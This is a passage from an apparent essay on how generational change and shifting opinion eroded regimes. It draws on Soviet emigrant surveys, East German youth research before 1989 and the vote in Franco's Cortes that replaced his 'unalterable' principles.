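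A simpler account is that people privately rejected the system and kept quiet out of fear. This is a form of preference falsification, which means publicly professing views one does not hold because telling the truth is risky. Among the emigrants who had led a protest, 83% reported some punishment, as did more than half of those who had led a strike. Taking part in an unofficial study group was much safer, and only 4% of ordinary participants reported any reprisal. Young people felt better able than their elders to stay out of trouble with the KGB, the secret police, but no better able to recognise an informer.

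Fear alone does not explain the emigrants' answers. They were safe in America and had good reason to criticise the Soviet Union, yet they still defended large parts of it. Many also thought some official bodies did real work. Among people who attended parents' committees only occasionally, 57% believed that ordinary members could influence what the committee did. The figure for trade unions was 21%. Participation seems to have meant least in organisations that had the least to do with people's own concerns.

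Each account is probably true of some people and some rules. Someone could sincerely support free clinics, silently resent residence permits and ignore the theory of communism. In a crisis, people who have been hiding their opposition need only a safe moment to reveal it, while those who have stopped paying attention to official doctrine have no settled opposition to reveal and may have to work out what they think once the doctrine is seriously debated.

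### Change from above

That argument began when a new leader allowed it. Brezhnev died in November 1982, and his two successors, Yuri Andropov and Konstantin Chernenko, each died within about fifteen months of taking office. Mikhail Gorbachev became leader in March 1985, at 54.

The political scientist Jerry Hough divided Soviet officials into generations by their schooling and early careers. In Bahry's summary, people born between 1900 and 1909, such as Brezhnev, rose very quickly during the purges, often with weak formal education. Those born from 1910 to 1918, including Andropov and Chernenko, had stricter schooling but started work too late to benefit in the same way. People born between 1925 and 1940 were better educated and began their careers in a freer atmosphere. Gorbachev, born in 1931, belonged to this last group, and no one from the wartime generation had held the top post before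 him.

Historians often connect Gorbachev's reforms with the "thaw", the relaxation after Stalin's death under Nikita Khrushchev, who denounced Stalin in a speech to party delegates in February 1956. Gorbachev was then 24. This was rather late on a strict reading of Inglehart's socialization hypothesis, since he had spent his whole childhood and adolescence under Stalin. The thaw can explain his reforms only if a person's early twenties, or the start of a career, can also shape lasting political views. The thaw was also less liberal than its name suggests. Platt and Nathans cite the sociologist Oleg Kharkhordin's argument that the state was replacing terror with surveillance by colleagues and neighbours, through bodies such as volunteer patrols and workplace courts.

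Evidence on lower-ranking officials only partly supports the generational explanation. Beissinger (1986), in *In Search of Generations in Soviet Politics*, studied newspaper articles on the economy by provincial party officials in Russia. Across the whole group, he found no significant divide along strictly generational lines. Differences appeared within particular subgroups, and the younger officials themselves fell into several camps. The birth dates of provincial officials would therefore have been little help in predicting reform, although the articles may conceal some disagreement because officials had to write within the party line.

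As leader, Gorbachev first tried to make the economy work, then moved on to changing the political system. In 1989 Soviet voters chose among competing candidates for many seats in a new national congress. In March 1990 that congress removed the Communist Party's guaranteed "leading role" from the constitution. Yurchak argues that the reforms also broke the ritual of repeating official statements. Once leaders invited people to judge those statements against outside knowledge, repeating them correctly was no longer enough, and doctrine that had survived decades of indifference proved weak under examination.

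Other members of Gorbachev's cohort tried to stop him. Three of the eight members of the committee that attempted to seize power in August 1991 (the vice-president, the prime minister and the interior minister) were born in 1937, six years after he was. Generational turnover had removed leaders who would probably never have begun such reforms, but it did not determine what their successors would do. The system gave so much power to one office that much depended on which member of the new generation held it.

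### Relearning after 1991

The Soviet collapse made it possible to test how durable political attitudes were. Adults who had spent their lives under one regime now lived under another, and researchers could ask ordinary Russians what they thought of both. In *Generation, Age, and Time* (2007), Mishler and Rose used a series of national surveys from January 1992 to January 2005, each covering 1,600 to 2,000 adults, to compare people born before 1945, between 1945 and 1965, and after 1965.

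In 1992, on a scale from −100 to 100, the oldest group rated the old Soviet system +15 on average, the middle group 0 and the youngest −3. These ratings are evidence against the idea that most Russians had always secretly hated the system. They fit Yurchak's account of detachment better, although an average near zero could also come from many admirers and many opponents cancelling each other out.

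Nostalgia then grew in every generation. The oldest group's average peaked at +51 in 2001, the middle group's rose by 33 points, and even the youngest group's reached +21 in 1998. In *Generational Effects on Attitudes to Communist Regimes* (1995), Rose and Carnaghan had concluded that generational turnover was eroding nostalgia for communism. Turnover did have that effect, but it was weak. Over thirteen years, new cohorts would replace roughly a fifth of the adult population. The average gap between the generations in these surveys was about 24 points. If the newcomers were that much less favourable than the people they replaced, the national average would fall by about five points. Within each generation, nostalgia typically rose by about 30 points.

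Support for the new system, which the survey described as having "multiple parties and free elections", also rose in all three groups. Generation, age and the passage of time together explained less than 8% of the variation in people's ratings. Adding people's views of the economy, corruption, their new freedoms and the president, along with some background characteristics, raised the figure to 39%. Mishler and Rose concluded that early experience has a lasting effect, but that adults learn a great deal from how a regime performs.

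Some of that 39% may reflect reverse causation, since people who already like a regime tend to think better of its economy and its president. Each survey also sampled different people, so the results cannot show which individuals changed their views. The ratings measure opinions of a government, not basic values, so they do not contradict the finding that most personal attitudes stay fairly stable.

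They do undercut a hope common in the 1990s. McFaul, in *Generational Change in Russia* (2003), recalled that American officials and analysts had expected a younger generation, free of Soviet habits, to secure Russian democracy. His surveys from around 2000 partly supported that expectation. Among people aged 18 to 39, 71% supported the idea of democracy, compared with 54% of people over 60. Nearly half of those over 69 wanted the Soviet system back unreformed, compared with only a tenth of those under 30.

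Yet the young did little to act on their preferences. They voted less often than their elders, and fewer than 8% belonged to any civic group. McFaul thought this was reasonable, because learning to write a business plan had an obvious reward, unlike learning how parliaments work. The Communist Party's share of the vote held steady through the 1990s even as its elderly supporters died. In Mishler and Rose's surveys, the youngest generation also gave Vladimir Putin the highest marks as president, and its approval of him rose over time.

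Mishler and Rose had warned that adaptable citizens will learn to accept whatever regime their leaders supply, whether it is more or less democratic than the last. Putin's later rule fits the warning. The generation observers had placed their hopes in, aged 18 to 39 in 2002, was 38 to 59 when Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Meduza's *It's impossible for the system not to change* (2022) reported that many politicians, journalists and activists then left the country to avoid prison under a new law against spreading "fake news" about the armed forces. Surveys taken since then are a weaker guide to what young Russians think, because anyone who opposes the war has good reason to hide it from an interviewer.

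## East Germany: secret youth surveys and the collapse of 1989

Much of the evidence about Soviet youth comes from emigrants, but for East Germany there are surveys of young people who were still living there. The Central Institute for Youth Research in Leipzig carried out more than 400 studies between 1966 and 1990. It asked pupils, apprentices, young workers and students what they thought of Marxism-Leninism, the ruling Socialist Unity Party (SED) and the state. Support for all three fell steeply in the late 1980s. A few officials saw the figures and did almost nothing about them.

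### The Leipzig institute

Young people filled in the questionnaires in groups, without giving their names. Walter Friedrich, the institute's director from 1966, thought this made the promise of anonymity believable. Censorship kept him from publishing any trends in political attitudes until autumn 1989. He described them in an article in the April 1990 issue of *Aus Politik und Zeitgeschichte* (Meier, Wielgohs and colleagues, 1990).

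*Fragen an die sozialistische Lebensweise* (Reinecke 2010) explains that usually only selected party and state officials saw the results of East German social research, and that the leadership increasingly ignored these results during the 1970s and 1980s. A handbook for youth leaders published in 1980, which members of the institute helped to write, described a generation "firmly bound" to socialism. The German Propaganda Archive, which translated parts of the handbook as *Youth Worldview Action* (1980), notes that the institute's confidential reports were less optimistic.

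Friedrich wrote that the institute could not make its samples representative, partly for political reasons, although the data archive GESIS labels a 1978 survey of 7,389 young people as representative. His colleagues tried to make the years comparable by pooling surveys and matching the groups on schooling, sex and political activity. The apprentices surveyed in 1981 and 1985 were all male. The figures for any single year are therefore uncertain, but large changes over time are harder to dismiss.

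The table gives Friedrich's figures for apprentices, most of them in their late teens.

| Year | Identified strongly with Marxism-Leninism | Fully believed socialism would prevail worldwide | Strongly attached to East Germany | Atheist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | – | 46% | 41% | 67% |
| 1975 | 46% | 63% | 57% | 69% |
| 1979 | 33% | 50% | 40% | 62% |
| 1984 | – | 50% | – | 63% |
| 1985 | 14% (men only) | – | 51% | – |
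| 1986 | – | – | 48% | 65% |
| 1988 | 13% | 10% (May) | 28% (May), 18% (October) | 64% |
| 1989 | 6% (October) | 3% (October) | – | 65% |

(Up to 1979 the question about attachment asked whether people were proud to be citizens of "our socialist state", so the earlier and later figures in that column are not strictly comparable.)

The official beliefs faded at different rates. Apprentices gave up Marxism-Leninism as a personal philosophy years before they stopped expecting socialism to win. Friedrich thought they had learned Marxist-Leninist doctrines for examinations but found little use for them in their own lives. Atheism, which the state also promoted, hardly changed. Friedrich noted that people usually settle their position on religion early in adolescence and seldom change it, as Inglehart's socialization hypothesis would predict. Belief that socialism would win depended more on the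 news.

Students stayed loyal longer than apprentices. In May 1989, 35% of students still identified strongly with Marxism-Leninism, compared with 9% of apprentices. Friedrich suggested that political selection for university places and the distance of academic life from everyday work explained part of the difference.

The nearest thing to a measure of the legitimacy gap comes from tenth-grade pupils in Leipzig, who were asked whether they thought those in charge were exercising state power in the right way. The share who said no rose from 25% in 1981 to 49% in 1988, and to 85% at the end of October 1989, by which time saying so carried little risk.

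### Generations or events?

Each survey sampled a different group of young people. Apprentices surveyed in 1989 were born about fourteen years later than those surveyed in 1975, so a fall between the two years could reflect a cohort effect, a period effect or both.

The speed of the later falls suggests that events caused them. The share of apprentices strongly attached to East Germany dropped from 28% to 18% between May and October 1988. A new intake started each September, and since training generally took about two years, perhaps half of the October apprentices were newcomers. If the others had not changed their minds, only 8% of the newcomers could have been strongly attached, an extraordinary gap between people about a year apart in age. Among young workers, who had no such yearly turnover, the share fell from 32% to 19% in the same months, though the May survey included only 150 of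 them.

Earlier trends had gone up as well as down. Apprentices' faith in the victory of socialism rose by 17 points between 1970 and 1975, then fell most of the way back by 1979. Friedrich linked the pride of the early 1970s to economic progress and to other countries' recognition of East Germany. He thought fear of nuclear war helped keep attachment high in the early 1980s, when the government's peace policy was popular. After 1985, many young people hoped that Gorbachev's reforms would spread to East Germany, and they turned against the SED when its leaders refused to follow. Late in 1988, 83% of young people said they liked Gorbachev, as did 90% of young party members.

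A study by Peter Förster, one of Friedrich's colleagues, provides a check because it questioned the same people repeatedly. It began in 1987 with a random selection of 14-year-olds from 72 school classes in two southern districts, and 1,281 pupils took part in the three rounds before the regime fell. The following figures come from Förster (2006), in *Warum viele junge Ostdeutsche den Kapitalismus wieder loswerden wollen*, and combine the two most favourable of five possible answers.

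| Statement | 1987 | 1988 | 1989 (spring) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I have a secure future in East Germany | 97% | 95% | 94% |
| I feel closely attached to East Germany as my socialist fatherland | 88% | 74% | 67% |
| The future belongs to socialism | 87% | 79% | 63% |
| Marxism-Leninism gives me the right answer to all important questions of life | 54% | 39% | 25% |

No new cohort entered this group, so generational replacement cannot explain the decline. The pupils aged from 14 to 16, when many people become more critical of authority, but Friedrich's surveys compared people at the same stage of life and also found a decline. A period effect is the simplest explanation of both results.

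Nearly all the pupils were confident about their own future, and almost all already had a training place, a job or a place at a higher school. Fear of poverty therefore does not explain why they turned away from the official goals. Even most of those who rejected the state politically expected it to keep looking after them.

Some of the earlier loyalty may have been pretence. Friedrich insisted that the data were credible, but he had an obvious interest in saying so. The pattern of answers partly supports him. A frightened pupil had good reason to endorse Marxism-Leninism, yet three-quarters of Förster's pupils declined to do so in the spring of 1989, when the regime still looked secure. Fear probably raised the loyalty figures in all the surveys, but a sudden loss of fear is unlikely to explain most of the fall before that spring.

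Other values changed more slowly. Between 1975 and 1985, while attachment to the state held up, the share of 18- and 19-year-old apprentices who fully endorsed seeking adventure as a goal in life rose from 14% to 40%, and the share who wanted fashionable clothes and a little luxury rose from 22% to 43%. These changes could well be generational. They may have made young people less patient with a government that told them how to live, but they do not explain why political support fell when it did.

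The loss of support did not immediately become a wish to abolish the country. In November 1989, just after the SED leadership had fallen, 72% of older pupils in another of the institute's surveys felt fully East German. By February 1990, as hopes for a reformed socialist state faded and unification came into sight, only 44% did. Eberhard Aurich was the second-to-last leader of the official youth organisation, the Free German Youth (FDJ). In *Nachbetrachtung Gelöbnis*, Aurich (2026) similarly concluded from fifteen statements by young people of the time that many had wanted to break with the rituals without giving up socialism. A government prepared to revise its goals might have kept some of their support, at least for a while.

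### The warnings

On 21 November 1988, Friedrich set out his concerns in a memorandum to Egon Krenz, a member of the Politburo, the SED's ruling committee. In the memorandum, published in English as *The Director of the Central Institute for Research on Youth (Leipzig)* (Friedrich 1988), he warned that people would distance themselves further "in the next one to three years", and on a threatening scale, unless the leadership found new ways of communicating with them. He asked for more openness, more democratic cooperation and more tolerance of independent thinking, but not for an end to socialism.

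Friedrich also explained why the leadership might be underestimating the problem. Officials reported selectively and whitewashed what they passed up the hierarchy. Membership figures were also a poor guide. He thought many young people would leave the FDJ if leaving had no consequences.

Aurich and two other officials tried again in the autumn of 1989. *Einschätzung der politischen Lage unter der Jugend der DDR* (Aurich, Poßner and Schulz, 1989) drew on the institute's surveys and hundreds of conversations. It reported a rapid loss of trust in the leadership, but surrounded the finding with praise for the party's achievements. Krenz, who had commissioned the paper, showed the draft to Erich Mielke, the minister for state security. Mielke warned that Erich Honecker, the SED's leader since 1971, could use it against Krenz, and Krenz asked the three officials to hold it back.

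They sent it to Honecker anyway on 9 October. By Aurich's later account, Honecker told the Politburo the next day that it was the FDJ's biggest attack on the party leadership since 1949, and demanded that Krenz dismiss one of the authors. Krenz withdrew the paper in return for a public statement by the Politburo. Gerhard Schürer, the head of state planning, recorded in his notes of the same meeting (*Persönliche Aufzeichnungen über die Sitzung des SED-Politbüros am 10./11. Oktober 1989*, 1989) Honecker's view that most workers and farmers thought the party's policy "was, is and remains right".

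Lack of information therefore did not cause the regime's fall. Its leaders treated bad news as disloyalty, which gave everyone below them a reason to soften it. They also faced a dilemma, because socialism was the main justification for having a second German state, as the party theorist Otto Reinhold said openly in August 1989. East Germany's communists, unlike Hungary's, could not count on still having a country to govern if they gave up their founding goal.

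### Kuran's model of hidden opposition

Friedrich's remark about the FDJ describes what the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification. Kuran used the idea to explain why the revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone, including many who took part in them. In his model, an opponent of the regime is safer pretending to support it than protesting, but loses some self-respect by pretending. Protest becomes less dangerous as more people join it, so each person has a threshold, the number of others who must already be protesting before he or she will join. The threshold falls if the person comes to dislike the regime more or to expect a milder punishment.

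In an example adapted from Kuran, ten people in an office have thresholds of 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 10. The person whose threshold is 0 protests alone, because all the others are waiting for at least two protesters.

Then the authorities refuse one of his colleagues a travel permit, and her threshold drops from 2 to 1. She joins him, and two protesters are enough for the other colleague with a threshold of 2. With three people protesting, the person with a threshold of 3 joins, and the process continues until nine of the ten are protesting. The last person would need ten others and does not join.

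Protest grew from one open dissenter to a revolt within a day, although only one person's feelings had changed. If her threshold had stayed at 2, there would have been no revolt. Even an accurate opinion poll would not have predicted the outcome, because the outcome depends on how the thresholds are spaced as well as on how many people are unhappy.

The model's main weakness is that nobody can observe thresholds before a revolution, while afterwards one can always imagine a set that would have produced it. The Leipzig surveys help a little, since they recorded opinions away from public view. They suggest that in East Germany, unlike in the office, large numbers of young people changed their private opinions in the two or three years before the revolt, so many thresholds were probably falling at once. Preference falsification helps explain why this loss of support remained largely invisible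 in the streets until September 1989.

### Leipzig, 9 October 1989

Events abroad lowered thresholds further. Soviet tanks had crushed an East German uprising in 1953, but in the summer of 1989 Moscow let Poland form a government under a non-communist prime minister, and Gorbachev publicly ruled out using force against allied states. The SED could no longer rely on the more than 300,000 Soviet soldiers stationed in East Germany to save it.

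Emigration hastened the collapse by showing those who stayed how many others were unhappy. On 11 September 1989 Hungary opened its border with Austria to East Germans, and tens of thousands left within weeks. Departures had long helped the SED by removing discontented people, whom it sometimes expelled or allowed to go. But now West German television showed them leaving, and 57% of apprentices in Friedrich's 1988 survey watched it every day. Aurich and colleagues found that most young people rejected the official explanation that the West had lured the emigrants away. They wanted to discuss the reasons at home, but the leadership said almost nothing about them.

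People in Leipzig already had a regular place and time to gather, so nobody needed to organise the protests. St Nicholas Church had held peace prayers on Monday evenings for years, and people began to march from there in September. Estimates vary, but the crowds grew from several thousand on 25 September to perhaps 20,000 on 2 October. Many chanted "We're staying here", which was a threat to the government at a time when thousands of others were leaving the country.

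The authorities prepared to stop the next march, on 9 October. They assembled about 8,000 police, soldiers and members of the workers' militia, and hospitals set aside extra beds and blood. A militia commander had said in the local newspaper that his men would defend socialism with weapons if necessary. People also knew that the Chinese army had killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in Beijing that June, and that the East German parliament had approved.

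About 70,000 people came. Shortly before the march, loudspeakers in the city centre broadcast an appeal for calm from six local figures, including the conductor Kurt Masur and three secretaries of the SED's district leadership, who had acted without permission from Berlin. Helmut Hackenberg, the acting district party leader, telephoned Krenz for instructions, and Krenz promised to call back. With the crowd approaching and no decision from Berlin, the local commanders ordered their forces to withdraw and to act only in self-defence. By the time Krenz called back to agree, most of the marchers had gone past.

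The commanders held back for several reasons. The crowd was several times larger than they had expected, so dispersing it would probably have required shooting. It was also peaceful, so they had no pretext for force. Some militia members had already refused to turn out in the days before, and Soviet troops were staying in their barracks. Historians have found no written order to open fire, and they disagree about how much credit Krenz deserves. But that evening a handful of local officials had to decide, and none of them wanted to be responsible for a massacre.

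Once people saw that the march had gone unpunished, protest became much safer everywhere. More than 100,000 people marched in Leipzig a week later. On 17 October, the trade union leader Harry Tisch told the Politburo that workers no longer believed the leadership, according to Schürer's *Persönliche Aufzeichnungen über die Sitzung des SED-Politbüros am 17. Oktober 1989* (1989). The Politburo removed Honecker that day and replaced him with Krenz. The Berlin Wall opened on 9 November, and less than a year later East Germany ceased to exist.

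### What surveillance prevented

All this happened in one of the most closely watched societies in history. In 1989 the Ministry for State Security, or Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time employees and some 189,000 unofficial informers in a population of about 16.4 million. There was one full-time employee for every 180 inhabitants, and the full-time staff had roughly doubled since Honecker took power.

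The Stasi was good at keeping opponents apart. In June 1989 its analysts counted about 160 opposition groups with only some 2,500 active members in total, and the Stasi had informers in many of the groups. No comparable open protest took place between the uprising of 1953 and the autumn of 1989. In Kuran's terms, surveillance kept thresholds high and made it hard for people to learn how many others agreed with them.

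It did not stop people from changing their minds. The strategy of infiltrating groups and isolating their leaders also did not work well against a crowd that had hardly any leaders and already knew where to meet. At a meeting on 31 August 1989, Mielke asked his senior officers whether another 1953 was about to break out, and one of them assured him that it was not.

The Stasi's reporting was often better than that answer. On 8 October its analysts warned in *Hinweise auf Reaktionen progressiver Kräfte zur innenpolitischen Lage in der DDR* (1989) that even people close to the system were turning away from the SED leadership. By then many of the regime's supporters doubted that Honecker could govern. More informers would not have solved that problem, because knowing who was unhappy did not tell the leadership what to do when members of its own party were among them.

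The Stasi's effects long outlasted East Germany. In *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (2021), the economists Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch compared places with many informers to places with few. Such places may always have differed in other ways, so they compared neighbouring counties on either side of East German district borders. These counties were otherwise fairly similar, but the Stasi's district offices recruited informers at different rates. Where there had been more informers, people trusted strangers and public institutions less after reunification. They also earned less, were more often unemployed and were less likely to work for themselves.

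The method cannot rule out every other difference between the districts, but the results fit a society in which a colleague or friend might be reporting to the police. Surveillance had made people careful with one another, but the Leipzig surveys show little sign that it led the young to believe in the regime's goals.

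## Franco's Spain: principles declared unalterable

East Germany's leaders were still defending socialism when they lost power, whereas Spanish officials voted to replace the regime whose founding principles they had sworn to uphold. General Francisco Franco, who had ruled Spain since winning the civil war in 1939, declared the twelve principles permanent in 1958. He died in November 1975, and within a year the parliament he had designed approved free elections by 425 votes to 59.

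### The twelve principles

Franco issued the Law of the Principles of the National Movement on 17 May 1958. The Movement was his single party, but the law defined it as the communion of all Spaniards in the ideals of the "Crusade", his side's name for the Civil War. De Diego González (2005), in *La tardía definición programática del régimen de Franco*, treats the law as a late statement of the regime's programme, which its political class then had to swear to.

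The Boletín Oficial del Estado's *Decreto 779/1967, de 20 de abril* (1967) reprints the principles with the other basic laws. They range from the nature of the nation to the need for more irrigation. Under them, Spain's unity was untouchable, Catholic doctrine would inspire its legislation, and its form of government was a traditional Catholic monarchy. Principle VIII allowed political representation only through the family, the municipality and the official trade union, and made every political organisation outside that system illegal. Principle V defined the nation as its past, present and future generations together, which is nearly the opposite of Jefferson's view that the earth belongs to the living.

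Article 1 called the principles "by their very nature, permanent and unalterable", and Article 3 voided any law that infringed them. Future kings, ministers, members of the parliament (the Cortes) and all public officials had to swear loyalty to the principles.

The National Council was responsible for guarding the principles and bringing up the young to be faithful to them. If a new law broke the principles, two-thirds of the Council could appeal to the head of state, who would rule on the matter. Franco tried to protect the Council from generational turnover. He appointed forty of its hundred or so members, who after his death would keep their seats until they were 75. When one of the forty seats fell vacant, the group would nominate the candidates to fill it.

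However, the Cortes could amend or repeal any of the regime's Fundamental Laws, including the 1958 law that declared the principles unalterable, by a two-thirds majority followed by a referendum. Roznai found the same weakness in most clauses forbidding amendment.

Principle II had a different weakness. It tied Spanish law to Catholic teaching, so if that teaching changed, the regime would have to change its policy to keep the principle. In December 1965 the Second Vatican Council, a worldwide meeting of Catholic bishops, declared in favour of religious freedom. Franco's government then amended Spain's charter of rights to protect it, and gave Principle II as a reason.

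### A different country underneath

At the end of the 1950s the government gave up on economic self-sufficiency and opened Spain to foreign trade. The economy grew rapidly, people left the countryside for the cities or for jobs abroad, and foreign tourists arrived in large numbers. Martínez Garrido (2025), in *Ciudadanía y cambio social en el tardofranquismo y la transición*, used the regime's own files to trace how officials reacted. In 1973 the Movement's office in A Coruña complained that emigrants came home on holiday as political enemies. In 1969 someone wrote to the Movement's secretary general that the tourist trade was selling off Spain's soul along with its land. But prosperity had become the regime's best claim to rule, so it could not easily give up tourism.

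After student riots in 1956, officials began warning that they were losing the young. Many young people, and some older people on both sides, wanted the winners and losers of the civil war to forgive each other. This was awkward for a government that based its right to rule on having won. In 1958, the same year as the Principles, an internal plan proposed forging leaflets and radio broadcasts from imaginary opposition groups. These groups would promise revenge and dismiss young people as incapable and pedantic.

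The Vatican Council's reforms helped turn some of the clergy into critics. Strikes spread from mines and building sites to banks, hospitals and schools, while illegal unions worked their way into the official one. Martínez Garrido finds a gradual change of tone in the files. Officials first described the public as an indifferent mass that a few agitators might mislead, then worried about its growing distance from the regime, and finally accepted that most people wanted a gradual move to democracy. These reports are poor evidence of how many Spaniards held each view, but better evidence of what officials believed, which matters because officials would make the decision.

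### Polling under a dictatorship

Spanish pollsters asked about politics for years before Franco died, and newspapers printed some of the results. López Pintor's *El estado de la opinión pública española y la transición* compiles national surveys on whether one outstanding man or elected representatives should decide for everyone.

| Survey | Preferred elected representatives | Gave no answer | Preferred elected representatives, among those who answered |
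|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 35% | 54% | 76% |
| 1974 | 60% | 22% | 77% |
| January 1976 | 56% | 20% | 70% |
| May 1976 | 78% | 14% | 91% |

Between 1966 and 1974, the balance of opinion among people who answered hardly moved, as the last column, calculated from the other two, shows. Far more people answered, which makes the first column look like a steady conversion to democracy. Earlier, some people had probably been afraid to answer, while others may have had no opinion. The balance jumped in the first months of 1976, much too fast for cohort replacement to explain.

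Surveys on the country's most important goal show a similar change. The share choosing peace, order or tradition fell from 71% in 1966 to 46% in January 1976. Roughly a sixth of the adult population is replaced in ten years, so replacement could have lowered the figure by at most 17 points, and only if everyone who died had chosen those goals and none of the new adults did. At least a third of the fall must have come from people who changed their minds or became more willing to say what they thought. Justice gained most of the share that those goals lost. Only 13% chose freedom or democracy in 1976, up from 6% in 1966.

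Younger people were still consistently less authoritarian, with the break at about age 35 for men and 25 for women. In January 1976, 43% of people under 25 had at least a moderate interest in politics, compared with 19% of those over 64. López Pintor estimated that no more than 15% of the population actively supported the regime and that 25 to 30% opposed it. The supporters were most likely over 35, while the opponents were more often young and urban. About half the country was indifferent, including many young people, and none of the studies he reviewed found a generation of rebels.

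The FOESSA Foundation, a research body close to the Catholic charity Cáritas, published large reports on Spanish society from the 1960s onward. In a 1973 survey it reported, 62% wanted an elected head of government, but only 37% wanted freedom for political parties and 34% opposed it. Decades of propaganda against parties seem to have worked better than the propaganda for one-man rule. Another pollster found 56% in favour of legal parties in April 1975, while a third found 41% in January 1976. The legitimacy gap on Principle VIII's ban on parties was therefore about half the population, though it varied considerably between polls. FOESSA's fourth report, quoted in *Los años 80. Cambio y participación* (1983), described a country that combined authoritarian habits with consumer ambitions and enthusiasm for Europe, and judged it ready for reform without much risk.

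Polls taken under Franco probably understate opposition, because people evidently claimed to have done what the government wanted. In December 1966, 49% of respondents said they had voted in the previous month's municipal elections, when only 10% of the electorate had. In 1976 the bias may have reversed, because democracy now looked like the winning side and, as López Pintor observed, the indifferent half tended to back whoever seemed likely to win. Publication was also selective. FOESSA's 1970 report came out without one chapter, which included a survey on attitudes to Franco.

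Preference falsification is less of a worry with factual questions, and only 13% of Spaniards knew even the best-known of the Fundamental Laws. Their attachment was to Franco himself. When he died, 53% told one pollster that they felt pain or sorrow, and another 29% called his death an irreparable loss. Within days, a different survey found that 70% wanted the new king to grant universal suffrage. Many people must have fallen into both groups, which was not necessarily inconsistent, since they could mourn Franco without caring about his principles.

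### From Franco's death to the referendum

Franco used to say he was leaving everything tied up, and well tied up. His chosen successor, Juan Carlos, swore loyalty to the Principles and became king at 37. He kept Franco's last prime minister, Carlos Arias Navarro, who tried to please both reformers and loyalists, failed, and resigned in July 1976. The Council of the Realm, a conservative advisory body, then gave the king a list of three candidates, none of whom was known as a liberal. The king chose Adolfo Suárez, who was 43 and had made his whole career in the Movement.

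Sánchez Navarro (1990), in *The Political Transition of the Francoist Cortes*, describes the dismay that followed Suárez's appointment. Share prices dropped, and a well-known historian called the choice an immense error. The one sign that Suárez might favour reform had come in June, when, as the minister in charge of the Movement, he urged the Cortes to make politically normal what was already normal in the street.

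His first test went badly. In July the government asked the Cortes to change the penal code, under which belonging to a political party was still a crime. The bill passed by 245 votes to 175, with 57 abstentions. That was enough for an ordinary law, but a Fundamental Law would have failed with the same vote.

Suárez's Political Reform Bill made the people sovereign and replaced the Cortes with two chambers chosen mainly by universal suffrage. It did not repeal the Principles. The Boletín Oficial del Estado's *Real Decreto 2636/1976, de 19 de noviembre* (1976) shows that the bill was to become another Fundamental Law alongside the older ones it contradicted.

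The National Council, which guarded the Principles, considered the bill first. On 8 October it approved a report on the bill by 80 votes to 13, with 6 abstentions. It asked for several changes, including the removal of an openly democratic preamble. According to Diario 16's *La ley del referéndum* (1976), the government did not send the preamble to the Cortes but still treated it as part of the law.

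The Cortes began debating the bill that would make the Principles obsolete on 16 November and voted on it two days later. The Cortes Españolas' *Diario de las Sesiones del Pleno* (1976) records that the first day's sitting opened with eight new members swearing fidelity to the Principles.

Opponents argued that no procedure could alter a principle that was unalterable by nature, and that people who had sworn to uphold it were the last who should try. The bill's sponsors answered that the law of 1958, despite its wording, could be amended like any other Fundamental Law. They said the oath covered the whole system, including its rules for reform. One sponsor was Miguel Primo de Rivera, whose uncle had founded the Falange, Spain's fascist party. He professed his devotion to Franco, spoke for "those of us who did not fight the war", and said he would let nobody call him a perjurer.

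The sponsors had the stronger legal argument, since the amendment procedure made no exception for the Principles. But the opponents were right that the reform was a change of regime, because it legalised everything Principle VIII prohibited.

The bill needed the votes of two-thirds of the members present. About a hundred members allied with a new conservative party threatened to abstain unless the government softened its plan for proportional representation. The government agreed to a minimum share of the vote for winning seats and a minimum number of seats for each constituency. The final count was 425 in favour, 59 against and 13 abstentions; Contreras, in *Victoria de la democracia*, reported 34 absent. With 497 members present, the bill needed 332 votes, and it would have had about 325 if those hundred members had abstained.

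The referendum followed on 15 December. MDWiki's *1976 Spanish political reform referendum* gives a turnout of 78% and 16.6 million votes in favour, or 94% of all votes cast. The left had asked its supporters to abstain, but *Datos comparativos entre los referendum de 1976 y 1978* (1978) reports that this had little effect. Franco had issued the Principles eighteen years and seven months earlier, coincidentally one month short of the limit Jefferson had calculated before rounding.

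The size of the majority is weaker evidence than it seems, because Franco's own succession law had officially won 93% in 1947 and the government again dominated the media in 1976. In the free election of June 1977, which is better evidence, parties of the left took 43% of the vote, the centre 35% and the right only 9%. The Principles remained law until the 1978 constitution repealed them.

### Why the Cortes voted for it

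Generational change among the public explains why reform was possible better than it explains why reform came in 1976. By then about 70% of Spaniards had no direct experience of the civil war, and threats of another one, or of communist revenge, had lost much of their force. But these changes had been building for years, and most people were making few demands. The abrupt change was the death of Franco, who had been able to dismiss ministers and many members of the Cortes at will.

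The ages and votes of Cortes members offer some evidence of generational change among officials. The five members who presented the bill were all born between 1932 and 1936. Of the 28 military members, many of whom had fought in the war, 13 voted against it. That was about half of the military members present, compared with a tenth of everyone else. But generals also had the least to gain from elections, so self-interest could explain their votes equally well.

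One opponent of the bill said in the debate that his colleagues were all wondering how to get back into the chamber. About 80 of them won seats in 1977. Members with a local following, who had the best prospects, supported the bill more than those who owed their seats to the Movement or the official union. Only one member who voted against it later won a seat in the national parliament. Still, some 450 members did not return, and many must have guessed that they wouldn't. Sánchez Navarro adds that they were used to obeying the government. That habit had limits, as the July vote shows, and the government needed both pressure and concessions to win in November.

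Strikes made it harder for the government to put off change, and the left called a general strike for 12 November, four days before the debate. But the strikes did not determine the outcome, since the opposition had demanded an immediate break with the old regime under a provisional government and instead got a reform run by Franco's former officials. Western Europe's influence was broader and more gradual. In May 1975, 74% of people in the seven largest cities wanted Spain to become a Western-style democracy, and its rulers knew that the European Community would not admit a dictatorship. Conservative politicians could also see from Western Europe that they could win elections. Nobody doubted that Spain would still exist after the dictatorship, whereas East Germany's leaders feared that without socialism they would have no country left to govern.

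Martínez Garrido is probably right that social change persuaded the reformers to act, and he accepts that they took the initiative. Franco's death gave them the opportunity, and the amendment procedure let them use it without openly breaking the law or, as they saw it, going back on their word.

These pressures would not have been enough if the guardians of the Principles had used their powers. An appeal against the reform needed two-thirds of the National Council, and only 13 of the 99 councillors who voted in October had opposed it. Even if the Council had appealed, the king, who had appointed Suárez, would have made the final ruling. The forty seats that Franco had tried to protect from turnover made no difference. One of his permanent appointees, Torcuato Fernández-Miranda, was president of the Cortes and publicly defended the change. Every safeguard depended on somebody's judgment, so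 automated guardians might have acted differently.

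## Iran: compulsory hijab in a secularizing society

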